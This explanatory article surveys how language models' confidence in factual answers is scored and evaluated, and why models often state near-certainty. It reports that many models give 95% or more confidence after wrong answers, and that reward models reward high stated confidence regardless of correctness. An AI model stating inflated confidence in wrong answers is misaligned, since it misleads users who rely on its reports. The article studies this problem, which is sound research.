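# Confidence ceilings and suggestibility in language models answering factual questions

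## What is a language model's confidence, and how is it scored?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. People use chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to give each answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. A user or another program could then accept the high-scoring answers and check the rest.

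When asked how sure they are, many models write 95% or 100% after right and wrong answers alike. Confidence scores that vary so little can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. How serious the problem appears depends partly on how the researcher obtains the scores and partly on the metric used to evaluate them.

### Four scores for one answer

The SimpleQA test set includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The reference answer is Michio Sugeno. If a model answers "Geoffrey Hinton" instead, researchers can assign a confidence to that answer in four common ways.

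The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it in the prompt. The number or phrase the model writes in response is its stated confidence. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked for a best guess and a percentage in the same prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) put the question and a candidate answer into a fresh prompt and asked only for a percentage. This requires a second call to the model, but it also works for answers the model never gave. The scale can also use words instead of numbers. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had models add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. Because stated confidence requires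 only text, it can be used even with a commercial model whose maker hides the token probabilities.

P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. A second prompt shows the model the question with "Geoffrey Hinton" as a proposed answer, and offers two options, true and false. The researcher ignores the text of the reply and reads the probabilities on the two options. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "Yes" and "No" instead, and compute

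$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model assigns probability 0.72 to "Yes", 0.08 to "No", and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The method takes two calls and requires access to token probabilities.

A researcher with that access can also skip the second prompt and read the probability of the answer's own tokens. Suppose the model gave "Geoffrey" a probability of 0.50 and then "Hinton" 0.98 (treating each name as one token). The product is 0.49. Longer answers get lower products just because they have more tokens, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which is 0.70 here. Ni and colleagues average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the same information, except that lower values mean higher confidence.

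This score takes only one call to compute, but it depends on how the answer is worded and on the text that comes before it. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, yet the probability is split between them. To test the effect of the preceding text, Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models (models whose weights anyone can download) fixed on four question sets and measured the token probabilities again under different prompts. The average score was 0.15 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.73 when the same answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking of the answers also changed, so the prompts did more than raise or lower all the scores together.

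The last score is agreement, which many papers call self-consistency. The researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on so that the replies can differ, and counts the share that match the main answer. If 7 of 10 samples say Hinton, the score is 0.7. This method needs only the model's text, but it takes many calls. Wang and Stengel-Eskin drew 10 samples in their main comparison, and Wei and colleagues drew 100. Ten samples allow only eleven different scores. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a match. Wei and colleagues compared strings of characters, while Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a small model that judges whether one statement follows from another, so that "Hinton" and "Geoffrey Hinton" can count as the same answer.

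| Score | What the researcher reads | Access | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes | Text | 1 with the answer, 2 if asked afterwards |
| P(True) | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Token probabilities | 2 |
| Answer-token probability | Probability of the answer's own tokens | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Agreement | Share of samples that match the main answer | Text | 1 for each sample |

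Some papers use different names from those in this table. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use "verbalized confidence" for both stated confidence and P(True), and most of the results they report under that name are P(True). Kim and Kang also count P(True) as verbalized confidence. But stated confidence is a number that the model writes, while P(True) is a probability that the researcher reads from the model, so a result about one may not hold for the other. The two scores can even rank the same pair of models in opposite order. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the squared error of both scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had a lower error than Qwen3-8B on P(True), 0.17 against 0.33, but a higher one on stated confidence, 0.27 against 0.25.

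Stated confidence and token probability are only loosely related too. When Ni and colleagues compared them answer by answer, the rank correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model and the question set. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order.)

### The question sets and how answers are graded

To judge any of these scores, a researcher needs questions with known answers. Three sets recur in this field.

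*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) presents about 95,000 question-answer pairs collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Joshi and colleagues built the set to test reading, so they supplied documents that contain the answers. Researchers studying confidence generally leave the documents out, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Most of the questions are now easy for the largest commercial models, so researchers use TriviaQA mainly with smaller open models.

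SimpleQA is the harder set. Its 4,326 questions are short, and each has a single answer that should not change over time, but their writers were told to make them difficult. A writer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed. The best model in their 2024 tests, o1-preview, got 43% right.

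SimpleQA's question writers searched for questions that models get wrong, so a confidence score that matches a model's accuracy on ordinary questions may well look too high on SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the answer key is wrong, so a few answers counted as confident mistakes are presumably correct. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, removing duplicates and wrong labels and balancing the topics.

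SimpleQA is too hard for small models and TriviaQA is too easy for large ones, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin test open models on TriviaQA and commercial ones on SimpleQA. This is sensible, but a difference between the two sets of results may come from the models or from the questions.

Biographies call for a different procedure, since a paragraph about a person is seldom wholly right or wholly wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had models write a biography, split the text into atomic facts (short sentences with one piece of information each) and checked every fact against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of facts in a biography $y$, its score is the share that Wikipedia supports:

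$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}(a \text{ is supported}).$$

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported atomic facts in the biographies it agrees to write. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, and the version of ChatGPT available then scored 58%. FActScore measures precision, not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Confidence studies treat each atomic fact as a separate answer with its own score. Agreement, for example, is the share of freshly sampled biographies that support the fact.

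The way answers are graded affects the results. Joshi and colleagues counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if it matched the reference or one of its Wikipedia aliases. Later studies often use another language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that such a judge agreed with a human on 96 of 100 TriviaQA questions and 99 of 100 SimpleQA questions. Many of the disagreements were over answers that were open to dispute, such as "a gun" when the reference was "a machine gun". String-matching rules are cruder. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule, which only requires one string to contain the other, with exact matching, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average. The models' stated confidence stayed the same and was already above accuracy in all 15 model-and-dataset combinations they compared, so the models looked more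 overconfident under exact matching.

Refusals can also distort measurements of confidence. SimpleQA has a separate grade, "not attempted", for replies such as "I don't know". Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the confidence stated with a refusal is almost always near zero. If a study counts refusals as wrong answers, a confidence score can therefore appear to separate right from wrong quite well, even if it is useless for doing so among the answers the model gave.

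### Calibration and discrimination

Once each answer has a confidence score and a grade, the scores can be judged on two properties. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 75% of the answers scored 75% are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their exact values. The three most common measures in the literature weigh these two properties differently.

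Write $f_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $v_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with $N$ answers in all. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{confidence}(B_k)\,\bigr|.$$

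Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$, so large bins count for more. Zero is perfect. The Brier score drops the bins and averages the squared misses:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v_i - f_i)^2.$$

Lower is again better, and a score of 50% for everything earns 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has an intimidating name and a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half. If there are $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

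$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(f_i > f_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(f_i = f_j)\Bigr).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

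In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives 100% confidence to 58 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones, and 50% to the other 8 answers, of which 2 are right. In the 100% bin, 58 of 92 answers are correct, or 63%, a gap of 37 points. In the 50% bin, 2 of 8 are correct, or 25%, a gap of 25 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.36. For the Brier score, each of the 34 wrong answers at 100% adds 1 and each of the 8 answers at 50% adds 0.25, for a total of 36 and an average of 0.36.

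AUROC is computed here by comparing confidence in each of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 348 pairs and lower confidence in 68, and the other 1,984 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 1,340 out of 2,400, or about 0.56, which is barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

If we replace the model's numbers with 60% for every answer, all the answers fall into one bin whose confidence equals its accuracy, so ECE falls to 0. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every correct answer ties with every incorrect one. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to trust. The Brier score still improves, from 0.36 to 0.24, although it is supposed to reflect both calibration and the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

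Confidence scores can also rank answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If every right answer gets 100% and every wrong one gets 90%, AUROC is 1 because all the right answers rank above all the wrong ones. But ECE is again 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than the flat score's.

| Scores for the same 100 answers | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
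| 92 at 100%, 8 at 50% | 96% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| All at 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Right at 100%, wrong at 90% | 96% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Real methods show a milder form of the same split. When Kadavath and colleagues added more worked examples before the P(True) question, calibration improved, but AUROC changed much less. ECE alone doesn't show whether a method got better at identifying errors or only lowered all its confidence scores to match average accuracy, so Kim and Kang recommend also reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC.

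ECE also depends somewhat on how a researcher draws the bins. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin instead of using bins of equal width. That rule would split the flat 60% scores arbitrarily among ten bins, and chance differences between the bins would raise ECE above zero. The choice seems to matter little on real data. Switching to other ways of estimating calibration error changed Kim and Kang's comparisons by less than 0.03.

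### Overconfidence and the ceiling

The top and bottom rows of the table both have an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 60%, so both are overconfident by 36 points. Overconfidence means that the scores are too high on average, and it is fairly easy to correct when it is the only problem. A researcher with a set of graded answers can see that this model's answers at 90% confidence were always wrong, and relabel that score.

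The scores in the top row have a different fault. Nearly all of them are at the maximum, which is called a confidence ceiling or saturation. Relabelling 100% as 63% and 50% as 25%, the true success rates, lowers ECE to 0 but leaves AUROC at 0.56, because the 92 answers that shared a score still share one, and 34 of them are wrong. The order of these answers was lost when the model gave them all the same number, and adjusting that number can't restore it. For this reason, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) classes saturation as a failure of validity, not calibration.

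A ceiling can also occur without overconfidence. A model that writes 97% after every answer is well calibrated on a quiz where it gets 97% right, but the same habit produces a very large calibration error on SimpleQA, where it gets far fewer right. On both tests, its confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be useful on hard ones.

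Two simple counts detect a ceiling directly. The first, the ceiling rate, is the share of answers with a confidence of 95% or more. It is 92% in the top row of the table, which happens to be close to the average that Cacioli measured in seven small open models. The second, used by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, is the share of all pairs of answers whose scores differ. It is 15% in the top row, and every one of those pairs includes one of the 8 answers at 50%. Those 8 answers also account for the entire small margin of AUROC above 0.5. The other 92 answers all have the same stated confidence, so it can't be used to tell them apart, though a different score from the same model, such as agreement, might still separate some of them.

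## How often do models report near-certainty on factual questions?

Small open models report near-certainty after almost every trivia answer. Larger and newer models vary more, and some of them tend to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones, even though most of their scores are high. The evidence for small models is fairly solid, but the evidence for the newest commercial models comes from small samples or from tasks other than recalling facts.

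### Seven small models on trivia questions

The most direct measurement comes from a study Cacioli ran in April 2026, with hypotheses and decision rules registered in advance. Cacioli tested seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All seven had been through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One of them, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

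Each model answered the same 524 TriviaQA questions without documents. Following a short prompt, it gave its answer and then its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. Cacioli used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same reply.

The average ceiling rate across the seven models was 91.7%, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8%. Cacioli had predicted an average above 60%. At least five of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right, so they must have given a confidence of 95% or more for a large share of their wrong answers. The software could not read a confidence score from some replies, and this happened more often when the answer was right (18.8%) than when it was wrong (10.1%). Counting those replies as responses that did not vary raised the average to 92.7%.

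AUROC was still above the chance level of 0.5 for every model, from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. A few lower-confidence answers can raise AUROC above chance, but not far. If a model gets 67 of 100 questions right and gives 92 answers the same top score, AUROC is at most 0.62, even if the other 8 answers are all wrong. A much higher AUROC requires a lower ceiling rate or useful differences between scores such as 95% and 100%.

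The few hesitant answers tended to be on harder questions. Averaged over the seven models, confidence tracked question difficulty with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the models carry some information about which questions are hard, but that most of it is lost when they state their confidence as a number.

Cacioli used one short prompt on one set of questions and ran compressed copies of the models on a home computer. Cacioli presents the result as the default behaviour of small models, not the limit of what they can do.

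### What the validity screen tests

Cacioli also put each model's scores through a validity screen, an idea from clinical psychology. Some personality questionnaires include checks for people who tick "true" to everything, and a psychologist looks at those checks before interpreting the rest. The screen for language models works in this order:

1. Label each answer's confidence "high" if it is 50% or more and "low" otherwise.
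2. If more than 95% of the labels are the same, or the model used fewer than three different values, call the scores Invalid and stop.
3. Sort the answers into four groups (right or wrong, high or low). If any group has fewer than five answers, call the data Insufficient.
4. Call the scores Invalid if the model gave low confidence to at least half of its right answers.
5. Call them Invalid if it gave high confidence to at least 95% of its wrong answers.
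6. Call them Invalid if low confidence was more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

Steps 4 to 6 also require a confidence interval that rules out chance. If the interval is too wide, the verdict is Indeterminate.

All seven models failed at step 2, meaning that each gave at least 50% confidence to more than 95% of its answers. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never went below 50%, so all their answers got the same label, high. Their confidence numbers must still have varied between 50% and 100%, because both models had an AUROC of at least 0.527, which a constant score can't produce. Cacioli's description of their output as a constant is therefore true only of the labels.

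The screen tests whether 50% would work as a threshold for rejecting answers. It ignores all differences above 50%, so a score can fail it and still rank answers well. For example, a model that gave 100% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would fail at step 2 because every label would be "high", but a 95% threshold would separate its right and wrong answers perfectly.

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, later corrected the screen and showed that its results depend heavily on that threshold. The study's 33 models, many of them much larger, each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The median model gave a confidence of 90% or more on 91% of the questions. The screen rated 24 of the 33 models Invalid with the threshold at 50%, but rated 28 or 29 of them Valid on the same answers with the threshold between 90% and 95%. The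 average AUROC was 0.697 and the best was 0.806. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95% with an AUROC of only 0.505, so passing at a high threshold doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The correction also removes some support for the April study, which had cited an earlier result that models failing the screen had a lower AUROC than models passing it (0.357 against 0.624). Cacioli no longer treats this as validation, since the screen and the AUROC came from the same responses. The software had also recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident answers, which the grader then marked wrong. None of this affects the ceiling rates, which are simple counts and the stronger finding. But "Invalid" in the April study is best read as "almost always above 50%".

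### The ten-category prompt

Cacioli also tried a second prompt, which told the models to sort their confidence into ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", instead of giving a number. Cacioli expected at least two models to avoid the Invalid verdict this way, but none did. Five models' accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to between 0.2% and 4.2%. (The abstract puts six models below 5%, but the results table has five.) Llama 3.1 8B scored 65%, but only on the 31% of its replies that the software could read. The reasoning model gave readable replies to 13.5% of the questions and got a quarter of those right.

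The wording of the prompt probably explains most of this. As Cacioli quotes it, the prompt asks how likely "the answer above" is to be correct, forbids reasoning, and never asks for an answer. It was also a system prompt, which comes before the question, so there was no answer above it. A model that followed the instruction literally would write "Almost certain" and stop, and a grader would mark that as a wrong answer to the trivia question.

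The same wording makes sense in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). In both, the model answered first, then was shown the question with its answer and asked for a confidence class. Asking for the class can't lower accuracy because the model has already answered. In the second paper, the Gemma model got 77.4% of its questions right, and Cacioli notes that it gave graded confidence. Its size, 27 billion parameters, may also have helped.

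The collapse is therefore weak evidence about verbal categories in general. So are the ceiling rates under this prompt, which were near zero for most models, because a class that doesn't refer to an answer doesn't measure confidence in one. A fair test would have the seven small models answer first and then choose from the ten classes.

### Counting ties between answers

The ceiling rate depends on where the ceiling is drawn. A model that writes 90% after every answer has a ceiling rate of zero, although its scores are just as useless for telling answers apart. The pairwise measure of Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoids this. In its general form, it counts only the pairs whose scores differ by more than a chosen threshold $\epsilon$. For $N$ answers with confidences $f_1, \dots, f_N$,

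$$\Delta_\epsilon = \frac{\text{number of pairs } i<j \text{ with } |f_i - f_j| > \epsilon}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

If all the scores are the same, $\Delta_0$ is 0, and if they are all different it is 1. Low values mean heavy saturation.

For P(True) with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, $\Delta_0$ was 0.670, so about a third of all pairs were exact ties. If those ties were all at one value, about 57% of the answers would have to share it. Raising the threshold to 0.001 lowered the measure to 0.605. The higher threshold is useful because P(True) is a computed probability that can take values such as 0.9998 and 0.9999, which are too close for the difference to matter in practice.

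P(True) ranked these answers fairly well overall, with an AUROC of 0.817, but 24% of the wrong answers tied for the maximum score, the one a user would most want to rely on. Even the strictest possible threshold, which accepts only answers with that score, therefore accepted those wrong answers.

The pairwise measure counts ties but doesn't show whether they are at 100% or 60% confidence, or whether the tied answers are right, so it needs to be used alongside an accuracy-based measure.

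### Two newer models and a faulty answer key

Newer models gave much better results on the same question set. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. Each model returned a short answer and a confidence score in one reply. The researchers excluded one question, about where French fries come from, because its answer is disputed. On the other 99, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, with calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.05 respectively.

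These figures are compatible with a high ceiling rate. DeepSeek got 91% of the questions right and Sonnet 92%, so a well-calibrated model should be very sure of most of its answers. Unlike with the small models, the wrong answers mostly scored lower than the right ones.

But DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers and Sonnet only eight, so each of DeepSeek's errors determines a ninth of its AUROC. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake and given it a higher score than every right answer, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86. Meyer and colleagues call their intervals descriptive for this reason. The study is good evidence that these two models' stated confidence carries information, but only weak evidence of how much information it carries.

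The numbers also depend on a correction to the grading. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the software had marked wrong, and changed the grade for four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's. The software had marked "Hazell" wrong because it didn't match "James Hazell". It had also marked a model wrong for correctly saying that Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, because the answer key said ten.

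A few such grading mistakes can be enough to make a model look overconfident. Suppose that DeepSeek gave 98% to each of the four answers. Each would add 0.0004 to the Brier score's sum of squared errors if graded as right, but 0.96 if graded as wrong. Grading all four as wrong would raise the Brier score over 99 questions from 0.042 to about 0.081. AUROC would also fall, because the four answers would count as errors with the confidence of right answers. If their confidence scores were typical of right answers, AUROC would have been around 0.82 before the grades were corrected.

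Such grading errors are not rare. When Cacioli rechecked one set of free-text questions, 83 of the 168 answers that string matching had marked wrong were right, and the models had stood by 80 of those 83. Meyer and colleagues found a similar problem in 100 claims that DeepSeek wrote about 20 people. An automatic judge labelled 20 of the claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but a manual check found that 15 of those labels were wrong.

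Grading errors can't create a ceiling, because the ceiling rate doesn't depend on the grades, but they can make a ceiling look more harmful than it is. The check by Meyer and colleagues was also biased, because they didn't review the answers marked right. They would have missed any wrong answers among them, so their correction could only raise accuracy.

### Confidence changes less than difficulty

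Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the gap between studies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of eleven models on six sets of questions. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

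The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the topic. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which they will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the test doesn't rely on an answer key that could contain errors.

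When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability of success was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest, with stated confidence rising by only 46 points between the two while the chance of success rose by 82.

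Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It doesn't require a bias towards certainty, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A ceiling is the extreme case, in which confidence hardly changes with accuracy and happens to be near the maximum.

Confidence can also stay nearly fixed at a lower level. For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose as the LifeEval questions got harder. A model whose confidence never changed would have a slope of 1. Claude 3 Haiku, which stated about 80% confidence on average, had a slope of 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, so its confidence fell almost as much as its chance of success. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for models sold as reasoning models, against 0.48 for the rest.

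LifeEval tests estimation, but some models had probably seen the life tables in training. An automatic judge found clear use of the tables' values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues looked only at replies that showed no signs of using the tables.

The other question sets are closer to ordinary fact-finding and reasoning. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia questions, SciQ has multiple-choice science questions, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The table gives average stated confidence, followed by accuracy.

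| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | LSAT-AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83% / 86% | 83% / 98% | 82% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% / 85% | 95% / 98% | 98% / 97% |
| GPT-4o | 93% / 85% | 92% / 97% | 86% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 69% | 95% / 91% | 89% / 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was close to the ceiling on all three sets. This hurt its calibration only a little on SciQ and LSAT-AR, where it was nearly always right, but more on BoolQ. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same accuracy as Gemini on each set, but its stated confidence was about 82% on all three. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as confident on the LSAT-AR logic puzzles, where it got a third right, as on the SciQ science questions, where it got 91% right.

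Cacioli's study also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and 86% on BoolQ is below the level Cacioli counted as a ceiling. The prompts may partly explain this. Michael and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer and for an honest estimate of the chance of being right. On multiple-choice questions, they also asked for a probability for every option, adding up to 1, so the model had to lower the probability of its first choice to give any to the others.

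### Current frontier models

Some 2026 studies cover the most capable commercial models, but few of them use short factual questions with no sources to consult. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest picture of how confidence scores are distributed, using MMLU, school mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, on 42.1%. For each of the six models in the main comparison, three values made up at least 78% of replies.

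Two Llama 4 models reported 90 more often than any other value, so a ceiling rate that counts only confidence of 95% or higher would miss much of their saturation. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, well above the range for Cacioli's small models. A model can evidently rank answers fairly well with only a few confidence values, provided it uses the lower ones when it is wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100. This looks like severe overconfidence, though some of the gap between confidence and accuracy could be due to grading or to the way the models had to answer. Its overall accuracy was 78%, which seems low for a model of its generation on tests this old.

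*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) comes closer to factual questions in everyday use. It tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that answer questions from evidence. When the evidence was buried among other material, 120 of the models' 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 were below 50%. Current models therefore still make confident errors, at least in this setting. However, the 80% cut-off is looser than the 95% used for a ceiling rate, and the errors may come as much from misreading the sources as from faulty recall.

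Results are better on some other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median calibration errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5, lower than for the 16 other language models in the comparison. However, the models were labelling texts, and a low calibration error doesn't show whether their scores were spread out. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The ceiling therefore may not disappear as models improve.

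A frontier model can also be badly overconfident while rarely reporting near-certainty. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, and only one was 90% or higher, but it succeeded on just 10% of the conjectures. The estimates predicted which conjectures it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714. These were forecasts about future work, and a model may express doubt more readily about a famous unsolved problem than about an answer it has just given.

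SimpleQA would be a good test because its questions are hard enough to produce many errors. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used it with two commercial models from 2025. P(True), a score read from token probabilities, had a calibration error of 0.547 for GPT-4.1 and 0.409 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.617. These results are poor, but they concern older models and don't measure stated confidence. Researchers do not seem to have published the distribution of stated confidence for any 2026 frontier model on SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified, so it is unknown how often such a model states 95% or more after a wrong answer to a hard factual question.

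### How far the prompt matters

The wording of the request can change a model's confidence scores even when its answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in a separate prompt. DeepSeek had been well calibrated in the first format but was underconfident in the second, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 91%. They call this second score P(True), but it is a number the model stated, because they had no access to token probabilities. Rephrasing the second prompt, or asking for the chance of being wrong, changed the scores by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

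Larger shifts are possible when the response format or prompting method changes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between models' stated confidence in two different formats. Cacioli also reanalysed data that Yang, Tsai and Yamada had released in 2024 on 11 older models. With the cutoff at 90%, 19% of model-and-test combinations failed the corrected screen under one prompting method and 60% failed under another.

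Changing the scale helps less. Dai and Wang found that models separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the scores clustered even closer to 100 and became less informative.

The difference between Cacioli's small models and Claude Sonnet 5 on TriviaQA could come from any of the ways the two studies differ, or a combination of them: the size and age of the models, the prompt, and how carefully answers were graded. Nobody has varied these one at a time. The choice of model clearly matters, since in a single study that used the same prompt on BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99% and o3's averaged 83%. Question difficulty affects models' confidence less than it affects how many of their answers are wrong.

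## Why do models say they are certain of wrong answers?

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have computed nothing that distinguishes that answer from a right one, or it may have computed a useful signal that had little effect on the number it wrote. Experiments on the internals of open models suggest that the second explanation accounts for a good part of the problem. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, probably makes the problem worse by rewarding high stated confidence.

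Some of this evidence shows only that a pattern inside the model correlates with right or wrong answers. Other evidence is causal, because researchers changed the model's training, prompt or internal activity and found that its stated confidence changed too. Almost all the causal work used open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

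### Rewards for high confidence

Post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models used with PPO give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, whatever the quality of the reply. If a wrong answer earns more reward when it ends with "confidence: 9" than with "confidence: 3", PPO will train the assistant to write "confidence: 9" more often, even if its answers get no better.

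The paper tests two changes to the reward. PPO-M adds confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that the reward depends on whether the stated confidence suits the reply. PPO-C adjusts each reward during training according to how far it is from a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error and kept the models' performance close to that of standard PPO. This is causal evidence that the reward affects stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the reward is the only cause. Calibration error could also fall because the models state lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

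According to *DirEAG* (2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of RLHF models could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, while another early study, by Xiong and colleagues, still found frequent overconfidence. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high.

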